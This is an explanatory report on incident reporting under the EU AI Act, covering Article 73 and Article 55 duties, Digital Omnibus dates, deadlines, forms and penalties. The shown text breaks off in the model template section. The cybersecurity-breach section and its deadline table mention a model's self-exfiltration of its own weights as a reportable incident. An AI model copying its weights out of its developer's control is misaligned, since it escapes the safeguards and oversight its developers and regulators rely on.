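# The EU AI Office and market surveillance authorities as receivers of serious AI incident reports

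## The two reporting duties, the authorities involved and the dates

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and directly binds companies and authorities in all member states, though most of its rules apply only from later dates. Two of its articles require companies to report serious harm to public authorities. Under Article 73, providers of AI systems in sensitive uses report mainly to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable AI models report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

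The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems and gave the AI Office more to supervise. Sources that predate the amendment, including some of the Commission's web pages, probably give the wrong dates for high-risk systems.

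### AI systems and general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model has significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A large language model is therefore a model, while the chatbot on someone's phone and the CV-screening tool that a small software firm builds on the same language model are both systems. AI agents, which carry out actions as well as answering questions, typically contain a general-purpose model and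 also count as systems, so both sets of rules can apply to them.

Lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems by their use. They banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, set strict duties for high-risk systems, and required providers of some others, such as chatbots, to tell people they are dealing with AI. All other systems face no obligations, and the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that these would make up 85% of all AI systems.

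A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act names eight sensitive areas and specific uses within each. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI used as a safety component of a product under one of those laws can also be high-risk, for instance in robot-assisted surgery. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

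A general-purpose AI model is classed as systemic-risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a model could cause harm at scale through everything that others build on it. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can change that threshold. It can also designate individual models as systemic-risk, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can then be decisive.

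### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four harms. The examples here on health and fundamental rights come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), and those on infrastructure and the environment are illustrations that apply the Commission's criteria.

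- **The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health.** A system misreads a medical scan, the physician relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers.
- **A serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure.** A system that controls part of a power grid wrecks a substation, and the operator needs years to replace it.
- **The infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights.** A recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
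- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** A faulty control system at a factory releases waste that contaminates a river.

Indirect causation is important because many high-risk systems only advise a human, who then decides. Under the Commission's proposed test, an incident indirectly causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. A loan refusal meets this test if the bank refused because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant. The Commission would exclude harm from users' wrong and unexpected handling of a system, but include harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

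Harm to fundamental rights is the hardest of the four to define. It is the only one without the word "serious", so on its face a single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool could qualify. The European Commission's draft guidance takes a much narrower view, under which only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter on a large scale should be reportable. Otherwise, the Commission reasons, authorities would receive too many reports that need no action. That may be sensible, but "on a large scale" does not appear in Article 3(49), and Commission guidance cannot change the law, so a court could take a broader view.

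Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if harm has happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose framework the Commission tries to match, has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could cause harm but has not. The Act's reporting rules have no equivalent category, so a near miss is not a serious incident.

The definition also refers to incidents of an "AI system" and does not mention models. This suits Article 73, which is about systems. But Article 55 requires model providers to report "serious incidents" too, and Article 3(49) contains the Act's only definition of the term. A model provider therefore has to look for harm that came about through a system, which may well belong to another company. The Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that model providers can use to show compliance, contains commitments on how to do this.

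### The authorities and what the reports are for

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. They existed long before the AI Act and work under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which lets them demand documents, inspect premises and order companies to take corrective action. The AI Act applies the same system to AI, treating AI systems for this purpose as products like toys or lifts, so incident reports go to an authority that can act on them. For systems that the EU's own institutions use, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes the place of the national authority.

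Article 3(47) describes the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and the Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. The Office is not an independent agency. Its core task is to supervise general-purpose models, but since the Digital Omnibus it also acts as the market surveillance authority for some AI systems.

The two duties are short enough to state in a sentence each:

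- **Article 73:** the provider of a high-risk AI system on the EU market must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred, as the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out.
- **Article 55(1)(c):** the provider of a systemic-risk model must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The law firm network act legal quotes the clause in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

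In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission gives four purposes for reporting: to warn authorities early of harmful patterns, hold providers accountable, allow authorities to take corrective measures in time, and build public trust through transparency. One report to one authority can be enough for accountability and quick correction, but detecting a pattern requires someone to compare many reports, possibly from several countries. The Commission's aims for reporting on models are more modest. *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that when the Commission published the template in November 2025, it expected the form to promote consistent and transparent reporting and to help providers keep their commitments under the Code of Practice.

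### What applies when

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus, and the amended Articles 111 and 113 as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | Providers of systemic-risk models must report to the AI Office. Providers of models from before this date have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
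| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including the AI Office's enforcement powers over models | The AI Office can enforce the model duty, with fines if necessary. Article 73 applies on paper |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Article 73 reports can fall due for new systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Article 73 reports can fall due for new AI in products such as toys and lifts |
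| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Older systems of this kind come under the Act too |

The reporting duty for model providers carried no fines in its first year because lawmakers delayed Article 101, which covers those fines, until August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change that schedule. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred obligations that already applied, including those of model providers.

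The timetable slipped for high-risk systems, by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for regulated products. In recital 40 of the amending law, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards, which companies need in order to know how to comply, and to the slow establishment of national authorities in some member states.

### Can an Article 73 report be due yet?

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its duty to report serious incidents does not apply to AI systems that are already on the market. This exception comes from the way lawmakers redrafted Article 113.

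Article 113 makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. None of them covers Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, therefore put the chapter's enforcement rules under the general date. The Digital Omnibus did not change this, but it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, as well as the requirements for such systems and most of their providers' duties. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk AI systems, and no company fits that description until Article 6 applies.

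Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that predate "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. This exemption covers the entire Act, including Article 73, except for the prohibited practices in Article 5. A credit-scoring tool on the market now predates the 2 December 2027 application date, so its provider owes no Article 73 report. This holds even if Article 73 can use the criteria in Article 6 as a definition before they take effect.

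The drafting is a bit sloppy. Section 4 of Chapter III has applied since August 2025, so someone could treat that as the chapter's "date of application", and anything newer would then lose the exemption. But the aim stated in recital 39 is to give providers of high-risk systems sufficient time, which only makes sense with the 2027 and 2028 dates.

Other parts of the amending law support the same reading. It removes AI in machinery from the Act's direct application and requires the European Commission to write equivalents of several provisions, including Article 73, into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Recital 42 explains that this date was chosen to align with the high-risk rules. That explanation would be odd if incident reporting for other products had already begun in 2026. The Commission's list of rules that authorities can enforce from August 2026 includes those on models, prohibitions,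 transparency and AI literacy, but not those on high-risk systems.

Some published sources suggest otherwise. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of Article 73 reporting, but it predates the amendment. *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems*, an entry in the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, treats the Omnibus as having brought the reporting duty forward to 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. This reading has a basis in the text, because the 2024 version of Article 113 delayed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, whereas the new version delays only the three sections of Chapter III. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, also stresses that the deferral covers only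 Chapter III, though its main example is transparency rules. These readings are right about the formal date of Article 73, but they do not overcome the missing classification or Article 111(2). The answer here is still an inference from the text, and no court has ruled on it.

Systems still under test may be a narrow exception. Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before marketing them, and its paragraph 7 requires them to report serious incidents during such tests in line with Article 73. Article 60 has applied since August 2026. Article 111(2) does not exempt these systems, because a test does not count as placing a system on the market. The reporting duty arguably applies even though Article 6 is not in force, because Article 60 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and it would be strange to permit the tests now but require incident reports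 only from December 2027. A company that runs such a test would be wise to assume that it has to report.

The exemption in Article 111(2) will also continue after the postponement ends. According to Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully marketed one unit of a type and model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If a hiring tool marketed in the autumn of 2027 discriminated against thousands of applicants in 2032, its provider would not owe an Article 73 report, unless the tool was meant for public authorities. AI software rarely goes five years without changes, so how many systems stay exempt that long depends on which changes count as significant.

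## What providers of high-risk AI systems must report, and when

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident the system causes, unless the system is exempt. The Digital Omnibus did not change the article's wording. The main difficulty is that a provider may have to report before it knows what went wrong.

### When the report is due

The AI Act, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The normal limit is 15 days, counted from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident, though some incidents have shorter limits. The period must take account of severity, so a provider that understands what caused a grave injury by the third day should not wait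 until the fifteenth.

| Serious incident | When the provider must report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Immediately after it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | Immediately after it establishes, or as soon as it suspects, a causal link | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days after awareness |
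| Widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days after awareness |

A provider gets more time to report a death than a disrupted power grid or a violation that spans several countries, presumably because lawmakers thought that the latter two would go on harming people while the provider investigated. For deaths, they instead lowered the threshold for reporting, so that a suspicion is enough to trigger the duty.

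The words "where applicable, the deployer" are ambiguous, but it makes more sense to count the deployer's awareness only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. If the clock started when either company learned of the incident, a deployer could notice a widespread infringement on a Monday and tell the provider on Thursday, after the two-day limit had expired. The European Commission's draft guidance mostly supports the narrower reading. It counts all three limits from the provider's awareness, although it uses "provider/deployer" in a passage on infrastructure. Until the point is settled, a careful provider will use its contracts to require customers to notify it promptly of incidents.

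It is also unclear what the provider has to be aware of for the 15-day limit to start. The safer assumption for a provider seems to be that it starts when the provider learns of the harm and has some reason to connect it with the system. An event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, so the limit could arguably start later, when the provider realises that its system was probably involved. But by then the provider already has to report immediately, so the 15-day limit would add little.

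### The first report and the provider's investigation

A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. If infrastructure is damaged and nobody can tell within two days whether the damage is irreversible, the Commission recommends that the provider file an initial report anyway.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities and, where relevant, with the notified body (the organisation that checked the system before it went on sale). The Commission's draft would give providers at most 24 hours to respond to authorities.

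To protect evidence, Article 73(6) also requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Read literally, this covers only alterations made during an investigation, so an ordinary bug fix might not be covered. The Commission proposes a broader reading that includes any change that could hamper the authority's assessment, such as updating software, changing configurations, overwriting training data or modifying log files.

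The rule could put a provider in a difficult position, because changing the system may be the quickest way to stop the harm. But the rule only requires the provider to notify the authorities first, not to wait for their permission. A provider can send a short, incomplete report in the morning and install the fix in the afternoon, preferably after saving a copy of the old version. Companies that update their software automatically every few days will need a way to stop those updates, or they may accidentally destroy evidence.

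### Deployers and real-world tests

A provider often learns of harm from its customers. Under Article 26(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The Commission would read "immediately" as within 24 hours. An authority should therefore hear of most incidents from both the deployer and the provider, which makes it harder for a provider to conceal one.

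If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. Under the Commission's draft, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. This could be a heavy burden for a small employer that uses another company's hiring software, since the employer has neither the training data nor the engineers to find out why the software failed.

Deployers also have a duty before any harm occurs. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. Through these reports, authorities could learn of some near misses that fall outside Article 73. According to the *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, deployers' duties start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules.

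People harmed by an AI system have no reporting role under Article 73. They can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*), and the authority must take their complaints into account.

For systems still under test, Article 60(7) requires more than the ordinary report. The company must also mitigate the problem immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test (myctrl.tools, *Article 60.7*). It must have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends. Mitigation will often alter the system, so the company would do well to notify the authority the same day.

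The Digital Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests of AI in products such as vehicles and machinery. Their test rules must include the Article 60(7) duty to report, with reports going to the sector's own authority. A company must therefore report a serious incident with an AI-equipped vehicle during such a test, but Article 73 does not apply to the same vehicle once it is on sale.

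### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft with a reporting form on 26 September, almost eight weeks late, and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

That final version does not appear to exist yet. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission listed the guidance among documents under preparation, and in May 2026 its consultation page still offered only the draft. The Commission does not seem to have published the consultation replies either, so it is unclear what respondents objected to or what the Commission has changed. While the consultation was open, DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry had broadly criticised undefined or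 vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, but that criticism concerns the law more than the draft. The postponement of the high-risk rules has made the guidance less urgent.

The draft is unfinished. It has a bracketed ellipsis in place of an example for medical devices, and a sentence on when to contact notified bodies breaks off after the word "if". The Commission also deferred most of its explanation of how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws, the subject on which it had asked for examples.

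The Commission defines incidents and malfunctions broadly enough to include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A malfunction includes any failure to perform as described in the provider's technical documentation. Most such events will never be reportable, because the duty to report depends on the harm that results.

In the Commission's recruitment example of indirect harm, the employer considers only the applications that pass the AI check, so no person sees those the system wrongly discards. The draft excludes "unexpected errors" by users but doesn't explain how to recognise one. If a doctor accepts a wrong AI reading, the provider may therefore blame the doctor, even though doctors can be expected to rely on the output.

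**Serious harm to health.** The Commission borrowed its list of serious harms from guidance on medical devices. It includes life-threatening illness or injury, impairment of a body structure or function (even a temporary one), and a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay. It also includes medical intervention to prevent such harm, chronic disease, and psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities.

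**Harm to property** is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The Commission says the amount of damage is not decisive but should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Authorities should also consider cultural value and effects on people's livelihoods.

**Infringements of fundamental rights.** The Commission gives no number of people or cases for its "large scale" threshold. Besides recruitment, it mentions credit scoring that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and biometric identification that frequently misidentifies people of different backgrounds. These patterns emerge across many decisions, so a provider that looks only at individual complaints may not notice them. Reporting of these infringements will therefore depend heavily on whether providers test their systems for bias after sale.

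### The reporting form

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* has five sections:

1. **Administrative information.** This names the receiving authority and the submitter, who can be a provider, deployer or authorised representative. It records when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it was reportable. The submitter classifies the harm, marks the report as initial, follow-up or final, and lists any reports already made under other laws.
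2. **The AI system.** The fields cover its name, intended purpose, software version and registration number in the EU database of high-risk systems.
3. **The incident.** The submitter describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, estimates how many users the incident affected, and lists the remedial action taken. There is space for the contact details of the person who first reported the problem.
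4. **The provider's analysis.** An initial report contains preliminary findings, first corrective actions and plans for further investigation. A final report gives the root cause, or explains why the incident was not reportable after all. The provider also states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate.
5. **General comments.** A disclaimer follows, under which submitting the form does not amount to a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident.

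The option to close a case as non-reportable and the disclaimer both make early reporting less risky. Other parts of the form need work. It still has fields for serial and lot numbers, and in one place calls the provider the "manufacturer", which suggests that it is based on a form for physical products.

The form measures scale by the number of users. The users of a hiring tool are employers, but the people it harms are applicants, and the form has no field for how many applicants were wrongly rejected. It also has no box for a widespread infringement, even though the two-day limit depends on it, and no field for the general-purpose model inside the system. If hiring tools from five companies failed because they all used the same language model, an authority could find the connection only if the companies happened to mention the model in their descriptions.

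### Incidents that go elsewhere

Under Article 73(9), if a provider of an Annex III system is subject to an equivalent EU reporting law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The provider reports deaths, injuries, disruptions and damage under the other law.

The Commission names three laws that it considers relevant:

- **The CER Directive**, on the resilience of critical entities, requires those entities to notify significant disruptions of essential services within 24 hours.
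- **The NIS2 Directive**, on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.
- **The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major IT incidents.

The Commission concludes that providers of AI systems used to run critical infrastructure have to report only rights infringements under Article 73. One of its examples is a system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and systematically picks low-income areas.

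This goes further than the law seems to allow. The exemption in paragraph 9 depends on whether the *provider* is subject to an equivalent law, but the Commission applies it to whole sectors. A grid operator has to report under NIS2, while the software company that sold it the AI system may not. Under the Act's wording, that company would have full reporting duties under Article 73, but under the Commission's reading it would have to report only rights infringements. The two-day limit for reporting infrastructure disruptions would then rarely matter, because providers of the systems most likely to cause them would be exempt. The draft is also inconsistent on this, because elsewhere the Commission tells providers to treat a severe disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible.

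It is also doubtful whether these laws are equivalent. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or network services. A disastrous decision by an AI system that is working as designed may not fit that definition, so perhaps nobody would have to report it.

Paragraph 10 also exempts medical devices from Article 73 reporting, except for rights infringements. If a death is linked to an AI medical device, the manufacturer must report it to the medical-device authority of the country where it happened within ten days, the same limit as under Article 73. The report is made under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, or under Article 82 of Regulation (EU) 2017/746 if the device is an in vitro diagnostic, such as software that analyses blood samples. If the device also worked much worse for one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to file a separate Article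 73 report with whichever authority the member state has chosen for that purpose.

This exemption excludes many of the cases people probably think of when they imagine AI harming someone. Two of the Commission's four examples of indirect harm involve a doctor who relies on a wrong AI result. Such software will usually be a medical device, so the injury would not be reported under Article 73.

AI in cars, aircraft and ships is also outside Article 73, because sector laws govern those products. Machinery is now outside it too, so the draft guidance is out of date where it lists machinery as covered. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, but the Commission has not yet written the new machinery rules, so nobody can say what incident reports under them will contain or who will receive them. Toys and lifts stay under the full Article 73 duty, and their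 makers may have to report the same incident twice.

### An example: a biased hiring tool

Suppose a German company puts a CV-screening tool on the market in January 2028, and employers in Germany, France and Italy use it. On Wednesday 1 March 2028, the company finds that the tool rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin. The company would not have to report this if it had put the tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since.

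The Commission lists systematic exclusion by ethnicity as an example of a reportable rights infringement. If this is an ordinary rights incident, the company must report it by **Thursday 16 March** at the latest, 15 days after discovery. But the company already knows on 1 March that its tool caused the rejections, so it has to report immediately and would struggle to justify a two-week delay.

If it is a widespread infringement, the last date is **Friday 3 March**. The definition in Article 3(61) has two parts, without an "and" or an "or" between them:

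- **Part (a)** requires likely harm to the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where the conduct originated or the responsible company is located. France and Italy satisfy this.
- **Part (b)** requires the same unlawful practice, by the same operator, at the same time, in at least three member states. Germany, France and Italy satisfy this if the operator is the German company.

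The company could object that the employers, not the company, broke equality law by rejecting the applicants. Three operators would then each have committed an infringement in one country, and there might be no widespread infringement. This argument would be hard to win under the Commission's draft, because any act or omission causally connected to the AI system counts. The draft describes collective interests as interests that a group of people shares. Equal access to jobs seems to fit that description, although the draft's examples, such as public health and democratic institutions, do not mention discrimination.

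The company should therefore send a first report by 3 March, even if it is incomplete. Software firms often sell the same product across Europe, so two days may be the usual deadline for reporting discrimination by widely used tools.

Article 73(1) requires the company to report to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred, which here means Germany, France and Italy. The form has room for only one receiving authority, so the company would presumably fill it in three times. If a provider does not know exactly where an incident occurred, the Commission would use the deployer's business location. Employers that identify the incident must also notify the company and the authorities. The company does not have to contact equality bodies, because each market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

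If the company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it would report only to the AI Office under the new Article 75(1a), within the same time limits.

### The penalty for not reporting

*Article 99*(4) does not directly penalise a provider's failure to report under Article 73. It sets a maximum fine, often cited by law firms, of €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The fine applies to breaches of listed provisions, which include Article 16 on providers of high-risk systems and Article 26 on deployers, but not Article 73. The Digital Omnibus added only parts of Article 25 to the list.

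A provider could still face the fine indirectly. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires a quality management system, and that system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents, so a company without them breaches the article. Article 16 also incorporates a duty to inform authorities when a provider learns that its system presents a risk, so concealing a continuing danger could be punishable too. The fine is harder to apply to a company that had proper procedures and fixed the problem but failed to send the report.

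The penalty for that failure depends on national law. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, which can include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. A state could choose the same €15 million maximum or a much lower one.

As the Act is written, deployers are more exposed to fines than providers. A deployer's duty to pass on incidents is part of Article 26, so an employer that fails to report a biased hiring tool risks the €15 million or 3% fine, while the company that made the tool may not face it.

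The rule is also stricter for providers under the AI Office. Article 75c(4) allows the Office to impose the same maximum fine for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". If two companies sold similar hiring tools and concealed similar incidents, the one that built its tool on its own general-purpose model would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, while the other would face whatever penalty its member state had chosen.

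## What providers of the most capable models must report to the AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report "relevant information" about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act sets out this duty in a single clause, whereas Article 73 regulates incident reports in detail. Most of the practical detail for these providers comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, a reporting template and Commission guidelines.

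### What the Act leaves open

Model providers must report "without undue delay", but the clause sets no deadline in days. One company might take this to mean 48 hours, and another however long its engineers need to find the cause. The clause also prescribes no form for the report, and lawmakers did not define "relevant information". The European Commission left model providers' reporting duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73.

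The Act does not explain when it is "appropriate" to report to national authorities as well. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page omits that qualifier and has the provider report to "the Commission and national competent authorities". But a recital only explains a law and cannot override its articles, so a provider that reports only to the AI Office can cite the wording of Article 55.

It is also unclear whether the incident has to happen in the EU. Article 73 reports go to the member state where the incident occurred, which presupposes an incident in the EU, but Article 55(1)(c) does not tie reports to a location. If a hospital patient in Chicago dies because a model also sold in Europe suggested the wrong dose, the provider arguably owes the AI Office a report, since the model could make the same mistake in Lyon. The provider could plausibly reply that the Act is meant to protect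 people in the EU.

The AI Act is even less clear about whether providers must report incidents that happen before a model's release. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general capabilities. A provider could therefore have to report an accident during safety testing. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a company could cite this exclusion for a model it has never released.

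The exclusion does not cover all internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that relies on an unreleased model to run its commercial services might therefore have to submit reports about it.

### Models and cybersecurity breaches

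The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines extend the Act's definition of a serious incident to cover models as well as AI systems. In the Commission's view, a provider must report any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms in the definition. This is a modest extension, because the clause in Article 55 would be pointless if models could not have serious incidents.

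The Commission considers that the reporting duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Exfiltration means that an intruder takes them out of secure storage, and self-exfiltration means that the model does so itself. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

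A theft of weights does not obviously fit any of the four harms, since nobody has been hurt yet and no infrastructure has failed. The Commission includes it because a breach may have implications for two other duties in Article 55, to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model from attack. This is a good reason to want such reports, but a duty to protect something does not automatically include a duty to report that the protection failed. The better argument is that if the provider could wait until the thieves caused one of the four harms, the report would come too late to prevent it.

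The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that does not report the theft of its model's weights should expect to defend its narrower reading of the Act.

The guidelines do not specify how serious an infringement of fundamental rights must be before a provider has to report it. The Commission's "large scale" threshold is in its draft guidelines for high-risk systems, which don't apply to models. If a popular chatbot gives unlawfully discriminatory advice many times a day, its provider cannot be sure whether each case is reportable.

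### How providers find incidents

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) fills many of these gaps for the companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers serious incidents in Commitment 9. Signatories promise to track, document and report these incidents throughout the model's lifecycle. They also promise to devote resources to this work that match the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement.

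The hardest part of reporting may be finding out about incidents. If a bank builds a loan tool on a language model, the bank knows which applicants it refused, while the model's developer sees at most the text that passes through its servers. A developer that lets anyone download the model's weights may not see even that text. It must still report serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk, because the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover such models.

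Signatories therefore agree to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases as well as their own monitoring. They also agree to help others, including users and companies that build on or modify the model, report incidents to the signatories or directly to the authorities. The Code requires signatories to tell people about direct reporting channels only "if available", so a company could arguably comply without setting one up. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, describes the commitment more strongly, as enabling reports "through clear channels".

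Providers have to keep some records before anything goes wrong, which gives "keep track of" in Article 55 a meaning separate from "report". According to act legal's account of the Commission's reasoning, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and short-lived, and may be gone by the time the provider learns of the incident. If a provider deletes its logs after a week and learns of an incident in the third week, it could be unable to reconstruct what its model did.

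### The deadlines in the Code

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets a deadline for the first report that depends on the harm the model's involvement led to.

| Harm | First report under the Code | Limit under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | No such category |
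| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days if it is a widespread infringement |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The time limits run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved, whereas those in Article 73 run from awareness of the incident. The two could be weeks apart. A developer might read about a failed waterworks in the news on 1 June but learn only on 20 July that the control software ran on its model. The two-day limit would start on 20 July. The developer would not need proof that the model caused the failure, because a reasonable suspicion is enough.

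The Code has no equivalent of the two-day limit for widespread infringements. If a hiring tool discriminates in three countries, its maker may have two days to report, while the developer of the language model inside it has 15 days.

These deadlines are outer limits, because Commitment 9 repeats the Act's words "without undue delay". But they apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

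Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after that. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The signatory judges this itself, at least initially, and having to report every four weeks gives it a reason to declare an incident resolved early.

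Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that hackers have copied the weights of its model. The first report is due by Saturday 6 March. If the developer sends it on 5 March, an intermediate report is due by 2 April. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. Nobody can take back stolen weights, so "resolved" would presumably mean that the developer has closed the security hole and dealt with the new risks as well as it can.

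When several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may include them in the report on the first incident, provided it meets the deadlines for that incident. This is sensible when a chatbot repeats a harmful mistake in many conversations, but it also means that the number of reports may not show how many incidents occurred.

Signatories keep their incident records for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later. They keep the model's main technical documentation, such as descriptions of its architecture and safety measures, for at least ten years after release. Signatories may therefore discard incident records years before the technical documentation for the same model.

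### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), and its fields follow Commitment 9. As act legal sets them out, providers give nine pieces of information to the best of their knowledge:

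1. **Dates.** When the incident started and ended, or the best approximation.
2. **Harm.** What harm resulted, and which person or group suffered it.
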